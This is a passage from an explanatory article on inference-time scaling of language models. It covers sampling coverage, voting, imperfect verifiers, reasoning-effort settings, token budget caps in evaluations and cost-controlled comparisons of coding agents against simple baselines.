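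On any single question, the chance that all k samples fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than the power law seen across a whole benchmark. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the power law appears when a benchmark has enough questions with success rates close to zero. As k grows, the model quickly solves the easier questions, and the remaining gains come from ever harder ones. The exponent b depends on how common the very hard questions are, and a smaller b means more of them and slower progress.

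Schaeffer and colleagues also used this explanation to improve forecasting. They estimated the distribution of success rates and calculated coverage from it, instead of fitting a curve to coverage. On synthetic data, this cut the relative error in b about tenfold, and it could match the older method with 100 to 10,000 times less inference. The exponent also varies between models. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) found that on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, the curve was steeper for models with more training compute. A small model's curve is therefore a poor guide to how much a larger model gains from sampling.

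### Voting and scoring level off

Coverage becomes accuracy only if the system can tell which sampled answer is right. A checker can do this for a proof. For most questions, the system has to guess, and the simplest way to do so is by majority vote.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. As the number of votes grows, the wrong answer becomes more likely to win, so accuracy on that question falls from 30% towards zero, even though coverage approaches 100%. If instead no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time, a large vote almost always picks the right answer. Voting accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore settles at the share of questions for which the model's most common answer is correct.

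Bay and Yearick measured this limit with 256 attempts per problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model, on 500 MATH problems. One attempt was right about 27% of the time. Voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and then hardly changed, while coverage reached 88%. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 77% with one attempt and 87% with voting, and coverage reached 100%. Voting can therefore be worth the extra compute, but most of the benefit comes from the early samples. It also needs answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers, so it is little use for code, where two correct programs may look quite different.

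Using a reward model, which is trained to score answers, does not necessarily work better than a plain vote. Brown and colleagues compared three methods: a plain vote, picking the answer with the highest reward-model score (best-of-k), and a vote weighted by those scores. All three levelled off at around 100 samples. On MATH with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest improvement from any method between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. As the number of samples k grows, best-of-k returns answers from the very top of the scoring range, so its accuracy depends on how many of the highest-scoring answers are right. If a wrong answer scores highest, best-of-k returns it no matter how many correct answers were sampled.

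### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Retrying until a verifier accepts an answer looks like a way round this, since it does not matter how rare the right answer is. It works if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Suppose instead that it accepts every right answer and also accepts wrong ones with probability f. On each attempt, the system gets a right, accepted answer with probability p and a wrong, accepted answer with probability (1 − p)f. If it keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, its accuracy is

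p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, this is 0.30/0.37, or 81%. The budget does not appear in the formula because the system stops at the first accepted answer, whether right or wrong. On average, the system stops after 2.7 attempts.

If the system may make at most N attempts and returns nothing when the verifier rejects them all, Iyengar's formula multiplies this ceiling by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f. The table applies the formula to the two invented benchmarks above.

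| Attempts allowed | p = 0.3 throughout, perfect verifier | p = 0.3 throughout, f = 0.1 | Half impossible, perfect verifier | Half impossible, f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 48.9% | 42.0% | 40.8% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 73.0% | 49.5% | 46.6% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 80.3% | 50.0% | 46.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 81.1% | 50.0% | 46.9% |

With two attempts, the imperfect verifier lowers accuracy by only a point or two, so a small trial would not reveal much of a problem. With twenty, it lowers accuracy by nearly nineteen points on the benchmark where every question is equally hard. On the half-impossible benchmark, going from five attempts to twenty hardly changes accuracy, but the share of impossible questions that end in a wrong answer instead of no answer rises from 41% to 88%.

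Reducing f helps far more than adding attempts. With p = 0.3, cutting f from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the ceiling from 81% to almost 98%.

### Inference Scaling fLaws

In *Inference Scaling fLaws*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested whether real verifiers are bad enough for this to matter. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. Each comes with a modest set of unit tests, which run the code on sample inputs and check the results. Extended versions of the benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, add many more tests. The researchers drew at least 50 solutions per task from each model, used the original tests as the verifier and treated the extended tests' results as correct. A solution that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false positive. One such program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers.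 The original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Among solutions that passed the original tests, the share that were correct closely tracked the model's single-attempt accuracy. For several weaker models, this share was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with one attempt and no tests. Resampling could never bring those models up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because even an unlimited budget would raise their accuracy only to that share. The problem came largely from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP+ tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted solutions were wrong.

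They then asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong answer does harm. They drew 200 solutions per HumanEval task and scored a correct solution as 1 and no solution as 0, and subtracted a penalty for a false positive. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models, even with inference cost set to zero. With a high enough penalty, making no attempts was best. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

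The best limit on attempts is low because a rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The paper includes a simplified model with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance that an attempt is correct, and the other 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. The next attempt then has a 26% chance of being correct and a 19% chance of being a false positive. If a false positive does twice as much harm as a correct solution does good, the system should stop after its first attempt. With these values, one attempt is right 56% of the time, and unlimited attempts would reach only 72%.

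Stroebl and colleagues argue convincingly that a benchmark should not use the same weak tests to select answers and to grade them, because false positives would then count as successes. Their evidence is narrower than their general argument. In the 2026 version of their paper, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, they acknowledge that they tested only coding tasks and have no evidence on the penalty in real deployments.

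*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) refines this result by studying verifiers that give a score, so the developer can set the minimum score to accept. If the verifier accepts right answers with probability t, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f). A stricter threshold lowers both t and f, and the ceiling rises if f falls by a larger factor. Suppose a strict threshold accepts half of the right answers and 1% of the wrong ones. With p = 0.3, accuracy rises from 81% to 96%, but the system needs 6.4 attempts on average instead of 2.7. Extra spending can therefore raise the ceiling, provided the verifier's highest scores are reliable. If they are not, accuracy stays capped however strict the threshold is.

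Dorner and colleagues also proved that results with few samples generally cannot predict accuracy with many. In their experiments on GSM8K, a small Qwen model wrote the answers and two larger ones acted as verifiers. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but increasingly different accuracy as the number of samples grew. An evaluator drawing a score curve therefore needs to measure accuracy at the sampling budget users will have.

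Iyengar repeated the comparison between weak and strong models on three coding benchmarks and found that tests accept a larger share of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. This is consistent with the earlier finding because a strong model makes so few mistakes that most of its accepted answers are still right. For example, the ceiling is 97% for a strong model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, compared with 81% for a weak model with p = 0.3 and f = 0.1.

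Asking several models to judge an answer is a common way to reduce f, but it works only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. A majority vote among judges can lower the ceiling if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of right ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Verifier errors also limit methods that use a verifier to steer a solution while the model is writing it. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* reports that these methods beat plain repeated sampling when samples are few but fall behind when they are many, because the verifier discards good lines of reasoning.

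Even an answer key can be an imperfect verifier, because a solution can reach the right number by wrong reasoning. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found such solutions at every sample count, and more of them on harder benchmarks. The wrong reasoning may not matter to someone who needs only the number, and it seems to be rare on easy problems. Brown and colleagues checked 105 correct GSM8K answers by hand and found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

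### When many cheap answers beat one expensive answer

Brown and colleagues compared prices on SWE-bench Lite, using the same scaffold for three models:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Cost per bug | Bugs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | $0.036 | 29.62% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | $0.13 | 24.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | $0.17 | 26.70% |

Five attempts by DeepSeek dominate one attempt by either GPT-4o or Claude. With 250 attempts, DeepSeek reaches 56%, which is more accurate than one attempt by either model, but it would cost about $1.80 per bug, more than ten times as much.

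However, these figures measure coverage, which counts a bug as fixed if any of the five attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug would not have those tests. In later work on the same benchmark, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab noted that high coverage is useful only if the system can pick out a correct fix. The tests were also unreliable for 11.3% of the bugs, sometimes passing and sometimes failing the same code, although excluding those bugs gave similar results.

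The comparison also gave the expensive models only one attempt each. A fairer test would sample repeatedly from both models and compare their score curves. Brown and colleagues did this with two Llama models, giving each the same amount of computation. The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage than the 70-billion one at every budget on GSM8K, MATH and formal proofs, but the larger model was almost always better on CodeContests. Taking more samples from a cheaper model does not help much if it hardly ever solves the problem.

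Of the invented systems in the first section, A is right 60% of the time for $0.02, and D is right 85% of the time for $0.90. If A has a 60% chance of being right on every question and a perfect verifier is free, three attempts raise its accuracy to 93.6% for at most $0.06. Sampling A would then dominate B, C, D and E, and the frontier would consist of A alone with different numbers of attempts.

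That result doesn't hold if A always gets the same 60% of questions right and the rest wrong, because more attempts then add nothing and D stays on the frontier. It also doesn't hold if the verifier accepts too many wrong answers. A's accuracy can reach at most 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4f), so once f exceeds about 0.26, A can't reach D's 85% on any budget.

The comparison also depends on the cost of checking. If a person checks each answer at the earlier figure of $1, A needs an average of 1.56 checks per question and costs about $1.59. A is still more accurate than one unchecked answer from D, but it now costs more, so neither dominates.

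Sampling many answers from a cheap model therefore beats using an expensive one when the cheap model has a reasonable chance of answering the questions the expensive one gets right, and when checking answers is accurate and cheap. Formal proofs and code with thorough tests fit this description well. Open-ended questions usually do not, because there is no reliable way to pick out the right answer.

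A buyer can use a small trial on questions with known answers to decide how to divide a budget between models, samples and checks. Iyengar used such trials to estimate how difficulty varies and how often the verifier is wrong, then chose a division based on those estimates. Across several benchmarks, the choices came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. The trial should also include any second model, because cheap models often fail on the same questions. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems had a correlation of 0.80, so switching between them would add fewer correct answers than one would expect from their separate scores.

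## Buying accuracy with longer reasoning

A developer can also use more compute on a single attempt. A reasoning model usually gets more hard questions right when it writes more intermediate steps before answering. Unlike repeated sampling, this approach doesn't need a rule for choosing among answers, because the model returns only one.

### How extra tokens help

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If it has to give the product of 37 and 24 immediately, it has only a few tokens' worth of computation to find it. If it first writes 37 × 20 = 740 and 37 × 4 = 148, the text serves as working memory for those results, and the model only has to add them.

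Developers train reasoning models largely on problems with checkable answers, reinforcing the reasoning that leads to correct answers. In the process, the models learn to break a problem into steps, try another approach when one fails, and check their own work.

Checking has diminishing returns. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time. All 20 are right in 67% of attempts. A round of checking that finds and repairs half of the errors raises this to 82%, a second round to 90% and a third to 95%. Each round takes about the same amount of compute, but the gains shrink from 15 percentage points to 9 and then 5. Real models gain less if they repeatedly overlook the same mistake, and checking cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

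Early work on test-time compute added this effort from outside the model. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had a model revise its answers in sequence or search among partial solutions that a second model scored. Choosing the method by question difficulty was more than four times as compute-efficient as best-of-k selection. On problems it already solved some of the time, a small model could also beat one 14 times larger with the same total computation. OpenAI released o1-preview a month later, and developers have since trained models to manage much of this process themselves.

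### What effort settings control

*Reasoning effort* is a setting or token budget that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. A setting such as low, medium or high influences how long the model tends to reason but doesn't fix the length. A token budget sets a maximum, and the model can stop well before reaching it. Agents call the model many times, so they usually have another limit on the whole task.

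Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published accuracy and runtime for several models at more than one setting. Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows what a token budget does. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of the MATH benchmark:

| Reasoning budget | GPQA Diamond | Runtime on GPQA | MATH Level 5 | Runtime on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
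| None | 66% | 1× | 68% | 1× |
| 16,000 tokens | 77% | 8.6× | 86% | 6.9× |
| 32,000 tokens | 77% | 11.8× | 90% | 8.9× |
| 64,000 tokens | 77% | 12.6× | 91% | 9.6× |

Doubling the budget from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens increased runtime by less than a tenth, presumably because the model finished most answers within 32,000 tokens. Accuracy on the science questions stopped rising at 16,000 tokens, while the mathematics score gained another five points. The best budget for this model therefore depends on the task.

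More reasoning effort does not always improve accuracy. Grok-3 mini took about twice as long at high effort as at low effort but scored lower, with 74% versus 76% on GPQA Diamond and 88% versus 91% on MATH Level 5. Chance could explain gaps this small, although agents sometimes show the same pattern.

A reasoning model's accuracy and cost both change with effort, so it has a score curve even if it makes only one attempt per question. Each effort setting counts as a separate system when an evaluator draws a frontier. Suppose that D, the invented system that scores 85% for $0.90, could also run at low effort and score 75% for $0.30. At low effort, D would dominate E, which scores 74% for $0.50. An evaluator who tested D only at high effort would leave E on the frontier by mistake.

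A model can also be on the frontier at one setting and off it at another. In the GPQA data, OpenAI's o3-mini is on the frontier at medium effort, where it scores 74%. At high effort it scores 77% but takes three and a half times as long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dominates it by scoring 84% in slightly less time.

### What it costs to halve the error rate

Epoch AI also estimated the slope of the frontier across models, finding that halving the error rate typically makes a model about two to six times slower, depending on the task. Going from 40% errors to 10% takes two halvings, so it would multiply runtime by roughly 4 to 36.

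A buyer can use the runtime needed to halve the errors to work out how much a smaller increase would help. If halving the errors takes six times the runtime, doubling the runtime removes only 24% of them.

These figures describe moving from one model on the frontier to another. Raising the effort of a single model can remove far fewer errors for a similar increase in runtime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first 16,000 reasoning tokens removed about a third of its errors on GPQA Diamond and multiplied its runtime by 8.6. On MATH Level 5, they removed more than half of its errors and multiplied its runtime by 6.9, which is within Epoch's range.

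The trade-off also varies between individual steps along the frontier. Moving from Gemini 2.0 Pro to o3-mini at medium effort cut the error rate on MATH Level 5 from 16% to 5% and took only 23% longer. The newest models in these comparisons date from May 2025, so the two-to-six range is a rough guide to the trade-off and weak evidence about current models' speeds.

### A frontier of open models

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) uses computation as the cost axis. The researchers tested open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, ranging from one billion to about 30 billion parameters. Their count of 19 models includes gpt-oss-20b three times, at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

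The five benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and two sets of 30 competition problems from 2025, AIME and HMMT. Each model answered every question once and could write until it filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process.

The researchers needed a more detailed estimate than 2N FLOPs per token, because that rule ignores the growing cost of attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the ones before it. For a standard model, their formula amounts to

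F = A(P + G) + B(P² + GP + G(G + 1)/2)

- P is the number of tokens in the prompt.
- G is the number of tokens the model generates.
- A is the computation per token that does not depend on length.
- B is four times the number of layers in the model times the size of the list of numbers that represents each token.

The published dimensions of Qwen3-4B-Thinking give A ≈ 7.3 billion and B ≈ 369,000. With a 200-token prompt, generating 2,000 tokens takes about 17 trillion FLOPs, 5% of them for attention. Generating 20,000 tokens takes about 223 trillion, a third of them for attention. Ten times as much reasoning therefore needs 13 times as much computation. A chart in dollars would normally show only a tenfold increase, because providers tend to charge the same price for every output token.

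Here are some of the accuracies that Prucs and colleagues measured:

| Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 83.3% | 71.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.7% | 63.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 50.0% | 52.0% | 93.2% | 92.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 80.0% | 70.7% | 95.4% | 92.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 56.6% | 68.6% | 95.6% | 93.4% |
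| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 43.3% | 55.0% | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.7% | 49.0% | 88.2% | 91.4% |

Their main finding was that mixture-of-experts models led the frontier, especially on AIME, HMMT and GPQA Diamond. These models contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, but use only a few of them for each token. In gpt-oss-20b, for example, each token uses 4 of the 32 experts in a layer. Because each token needs less computation, the models can reason for longer on the same compute budget.

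The evidence for this advantage is limited, because only three of the models use the design and they come from two developers. All three are also recent, while some of the ordinary models were never trained for long reasoning. The fairest comparison is between two Qwen models. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking uses about 3 billion parameters per token, slightly fewer than Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and scored higher on all five benchmarks. It solved 22 of the 30 HMMT problems, while the 4B model solved 17. However, the 30B model has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory, which FLOPs don't measure, so its advantage in hardware cost may be smaller.

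Prucs and colleagues found that accuracy rises quickly with compute at first and then flattens. It flattened below 10^16 FLOPs per question on GSM8K and MATH-500, and at higher compute on the harder benchmarks. They conclude that extra reasoning cannot help a model solve problems beyond its ability.

Most of this pattern comes from comparing different models, each run at its natural length. A model may use a lot of compute and score poorly because its training was worse, and GSM8K scores flatten partly because the best models already answer nearly all the questions correctly. The gpt-oss results are better evidence because only the reasoning effort changes. Raising effort from low to high improved accuracy by less than a point on GSM8K. On MATH-500, accuracy rose six points from low to medium effort and then stopped rising. On GPQA Diamond, it rose fourteen points from low to medium and two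 more from medium to high. On AIME, it rose 23 points from medium to high, more than it had from low to medium, so that curve had not started to flatten.

The paper also argues that long reasoning can replace parameters. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, one of the smaller models, scored almost three times as high on AIME as Gemma 3 27B. Training explains some of that gap, because the Instruct version of the same Qwen model, which is not trained for long reasoning, also beat Gemma by a wide margin. The two Qwen versions differ by 27 points on AIME but only two on GSM8K, and this difference is a better indication of how much reasoning adds.

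Almost all the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, so a large share of the cost at high effort goes to questions the model will fail anyway. Long reasoning may not be the cause of these failures, since hard questions lead to both. A system that stopped early on questions it seemed likely to fail could save money, but it would also abandon some it could have solved.

To track progress, the researchers divide a model's average accuracy by the base-10 logarithm of its average FLOPs. This score rose between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but it is a poor way to compare two systems. A model with 70% accuracy at 10^14 FLOPs scores 5.0, and so does one with 75% at 10^15, although the second uses ten times the compute for five more percentage points. The comparison also depends on the unit of compute. If compute is measured in trillions of FLOPs, the same models score 35 and 25.

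Prucs and colleagues sometimes measured accuracies well below those the developers reported. DeepSeek reported 76.3% on AIME for its 8-billion-parameter model, but they measured 50.0%. They used one attempt per question and added a slight penalty for repeated tokens, which may affect some models more than others. The exact order of models on this frontier is therefore less reliable than its general shape.

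### Three ways to trace a score curve

The most direct way to trace a curve is to run the system separately at each budget or effort setting, as Epoch AI did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This shows what a user would get at each setting, but it is expensive because separate runs at one, two, four and eight million tokens use up to 15 million tokens per task in total.

An evaluator can instead do one long run and score the work at intermediate points, which takes at most eight million tokens in the same example. A third option is to apply a tighter budget to transcripts of finished runs, counting a task as failed if the agent did not submit a correct answer within that budget.

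The three methods can give different results for the same run. For example, if an agent fixes a software bug after 400,000 tokens, then uses another 600,000 to test the fix before submitting it, its score at a budget of 500,000 tokens may depend on the method.

- Intermediate scoring of its files gives a pass, because the fix was already there.
- Cutting the transcript gives a fail, because the agent had not submitted anything.
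- A separate run could go either way. An agent that knows its limit might skip most of the tests and submit in time, or it might rush and get the fix wrong.

A separate run at a given token limit is the best guide for a user who will set that limit. The other methods show how far a system had got under a different limit, and a system with a generous limit may explore more and submit later. But separate runs make new random choices at each limit, so their curves are less smooth and need more attempts.

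*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used intermediate scores. For each run, the researchers recorded the token count at which the model first submitted a right answer. The run scores 0 at budgets below that count and 1 above it, and the curve shows the average score over all runs. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, they used the best score the model reached.

A curve built this way can never fall, because a right answer still counts even if the model later replaces it with a wrong one. Separate runs can show a decline, as they did for Grok-3 mini. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, did not change, because models that found a right answer kept it.

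The same study cut off its recorded runs at smaller budgets to compare one long attempt with several short ones. It did not rerun the models under those smaller limits, so its low-budget results may be too low for a model that would have worked faster if given the smaller limit.

### Budgets of millions of tokens

In the study, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, compared three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5 to GPT-5.4). All six models used the same scaffold on five benchmarks, with ten runs per task.

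Token limits ranged from 5 million to 30 million per run. Whenever the text in use exceeded 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary so that the model could continue. Models could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the feedback showed whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only acknowledged the submission. A second model ended runs that kept repeating the same answer.

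The researchers compared accuracy at these limits with accuracy at the budgets evaluators typically use. The last column below divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget, because the increases were very different in size:

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Limit in the study | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
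| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores were still rising for all six models at the budget limit, and the budget had been increased only slightly, so a larger one may bring further gains. The researchers treated a curve as flat if it was gaining less than one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the final doubling, or 0.3 points for that doubling. On HealthBench, all six curves were flat before they reached the typical budget. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only twelve problems and the gain differed greatly between models.

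Some of the improvement came from feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback but only 9.3 without it. The second figure is closer to what a user without a verifier could expect.

The transcripts also show when splitting a token budget among several attempts works better than using it all on one. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the full budget among ten shorter runs raised coverage from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, coverage rose only from 63% to 65%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten runs than with one. Splitting began to help at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at about 9 million on FrontierMath, because each attempt needs enough tokens to make progress. Without a verifier, the ten runs would help less.

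### The argument over budget caps

Evaluators cap token budgets to keep tests affordable and comparable. Even with a limit of 30 million tokens per run, the study's SWE-Bench Pro tests could have used up to 30 billion tokens per model, since each of the 100 tasks was run ten times. According to an earlier AISI post on cybersecurity tests, raising the cap rarely changed results until recently, because agents lost track of their progress or could not recover from failures.

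AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that fixed token caps now make systems look less capable than they are. About 8% of its short cybersecurity challenges were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. A longer task, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A token cap lowers performance most on long tasks. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent needed rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. When an agent fails a long task under a tight cap, the score does not show whether it was unable to do the task or ran out of tokens.

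The token budget affects estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best current models at an 80% success rate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. If the tokens needed were exactly proportional to task length, 20 times the budget would allow tasks 20 times longer. The horizon grew only sevenfold, so lack of tokens was a major limit but not the only one.

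Token caps also distort comparisons between models, because newer models tend to gain more from a large budget. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. Even an evaluator who gave every model the same 2.5-million-token cap would have underestimated how quickly models were improving.

How much a token cap reduces performance depends on the size of the cap. AISI reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. Typical budgets for those benchmarks already reach 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, so the gains beyond them were much smaller. On HealthBench, even a 16,000-token cap barely reduces performance.

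A capped score can also be what a buyer needs. A company that will pay at most $0.50 per question doesn't need to know how accurate a model is at $50. But a safety evaluator who wants to know what a well-funded attacker could do needs results from the high end of the range, particularly as falling prices let more people afford that much reasoning.

Publishing the whole score curve lets each reader look up the accuracy at their own budget. It also shows whether accuracy was still rising when the test stopped, in which case the final score is only a lower bound on what the model could reach with a larger budget. But of the 61 sources of benchmark results that the AISI researchers checked, 42 gave no token limit and 57 gave no cost limit.

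A curve still needs a description of the scaffold, the feedback and the number of submissions, since all of these change its shape. For buyers, it should also show cost in dollars. The AISI study counts input, output and reasoning tokens together, so two models with the same score at 10 million tokens could cost very different amounts to run.

Evaluators also have to decide where the curve should end. AISI is working on a minimum informative budget for each test, the point at which more compute stops enabling a model to solve new tasks. It also hopes to predict high-budget results from low-budget runs, which would remove much of the expense. Dorner and colleagues found that accuracy with a few samples does not generally predict accuracy with many, which suggests that this will be hard, at least for systems that depend on a verifier.

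## What cost-controlled comparisons of agents found

Repeated sampling and longer reasoning both raise accuracy at extra cost, so an agent that calls its model many times should beat a single call even if its design adds nothing. Several research groups have tested how much of an agent's advantage remains when a simpler system has the same budget.

### Simple baselines on HumanEval

In early 2024, coding agents competed on leaderboards that showed accuracy but not cost. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this encouraged developers to build more expensive agents and to credit the higher scores to planning, reflection or debugging, when plain retrying might have produced the same gains. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million.

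They tested the argument on HumanEval, using a version in which all 164 short Python problems come with example tests. They reran three published agents that try to repair code when it fails its tests:

- *Reflexion* has the model write down why its code failed before it tries again.
- *LDB* runs the faulty program and has a model debug it from what happened during the run.
- *LATS* explores alternative versions of the program as branches of a search tree.

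They compared these agents with a single call to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 and with three simple baselines:

- *Retry* calls GPT-4 up to five times and stops at the first program that passes the example tests. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, stays at zero, but the answers still vary slightly.
- *Warming* does the same but raises the temperature from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, so that later attempts differ more.
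- *Escalation* starts with the small model Llama-3 8B. Each time a program fails the tests, it moves to a more expensive model: GPT-3.5, then Llama-3 70B, then GPT-4.

These are the main results, averaged over five runs:

| System | Accuracy | Cost for 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one call | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
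| LDB, GPT-4 writing and GPT-3.5 debugging | 91.0% | $2.19 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent for less than half the price. Their scores differed by 0.1 points, which is less than one problem. LATS with GPT-4 cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than a single call to GPT-4. Reflexion also solved fewer problems than the single call and cost twice as much.

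Warming allows up to five calls per problem but cost only 27% more than a single call, because most programs passed on the first attempt. It removed about a third of GPT-4's errors.

The strongest evidence for a complex design is the version of LDB in which GPT-4 writes the code and the cheaper GPT-3.5 debugs it. Nothing in the table dominates it under the standard definition. But a developer could send 88% of problems to warming and the rest to escalation, and solve about 92.2% of them for the same $2.19. Kapoor and colleagues include such mixtures when drawing their frontier, so this version of LDB isn't on it.

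The published papers overstated the agents' advantage, partly by understating the baseline's accuracy. The LDB paper reported 75.0% accuracy for GPT-4 alone, whereas Kapoor and colleagues measured 89.6%. Their use of a newer version of GPT-4 explains little of this gap, because the June 2023 version scored 86.5% in the same set-up. LATS had a published accuracy of 94.4%, but its developers left out four problems and marked some wrong programs as correct.

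Kapoor and colleagues accept that reflection and debugging may help on harder work such as SWE-bench. GPT-4 solved nine tenths of HumanEval in one call, so a better agent design could raise the score only slightly. They argue that the agents' developers had not shown a benefit, because no paper that they knew of had compared a new agent with retry, warming or escalation on HumanEval.

### Reasoning strategies at equal budgets

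Wang, Jain and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion shortly before in *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024). They compared published reasoning strategies with self-consistency, a majority vote over answers that include written reasoning. The tests covered mathematics, common-sense questions and HotPotQA, whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

Each strategy could use up to 20 model calls or 10,000 tokens per question. In multi-agent debate, six copies of a model answered, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two more rounds, for a total of 18 calls. Reflexion used up to 19 calls, with ten attempts and nine reflections. Self-consistency regularly beat both at the same budget, except on HotPotQA, where it was about level with them. It also beat three prompting methods in most tests, although one of them, which has the model plan before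 answering, did better on HotPotQA when combined with voting.

Debate is identical to self-consistency for the first six calls, because the six copies of the model have not yet read one another's answers. From the seventh call, its accuracy rises more slowly than plain voting's. Wang and colleagues found that the answers became less varied with each round, which suggests that the copies were settling on shared mistakes. Later rounds also use more tokens, because every copy has to read the earlier discussion.

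One complex strategy, Tree of Thoughts, did far better than voting at equal budgets when GPT-4 used it on the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24. In this method, a model proposes partial solutions, evaluates them and continues only with the promising ones. Voting levelled off early, while the tree search kept improving, though it needed a large budget to do so. With GPT-3.5, voting won by a wide margin. Tree search depends on the model's ability to evaluate its own partial solutions, and Wang and colleagues found that the models of the time generally did this poorly.

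These results may not apply to current models, which plan, check and backtrack within a single answer. A fair baseline for these models would also include the same model reasoning for longer without any added strategy.

### Designing for accuracy and cost together

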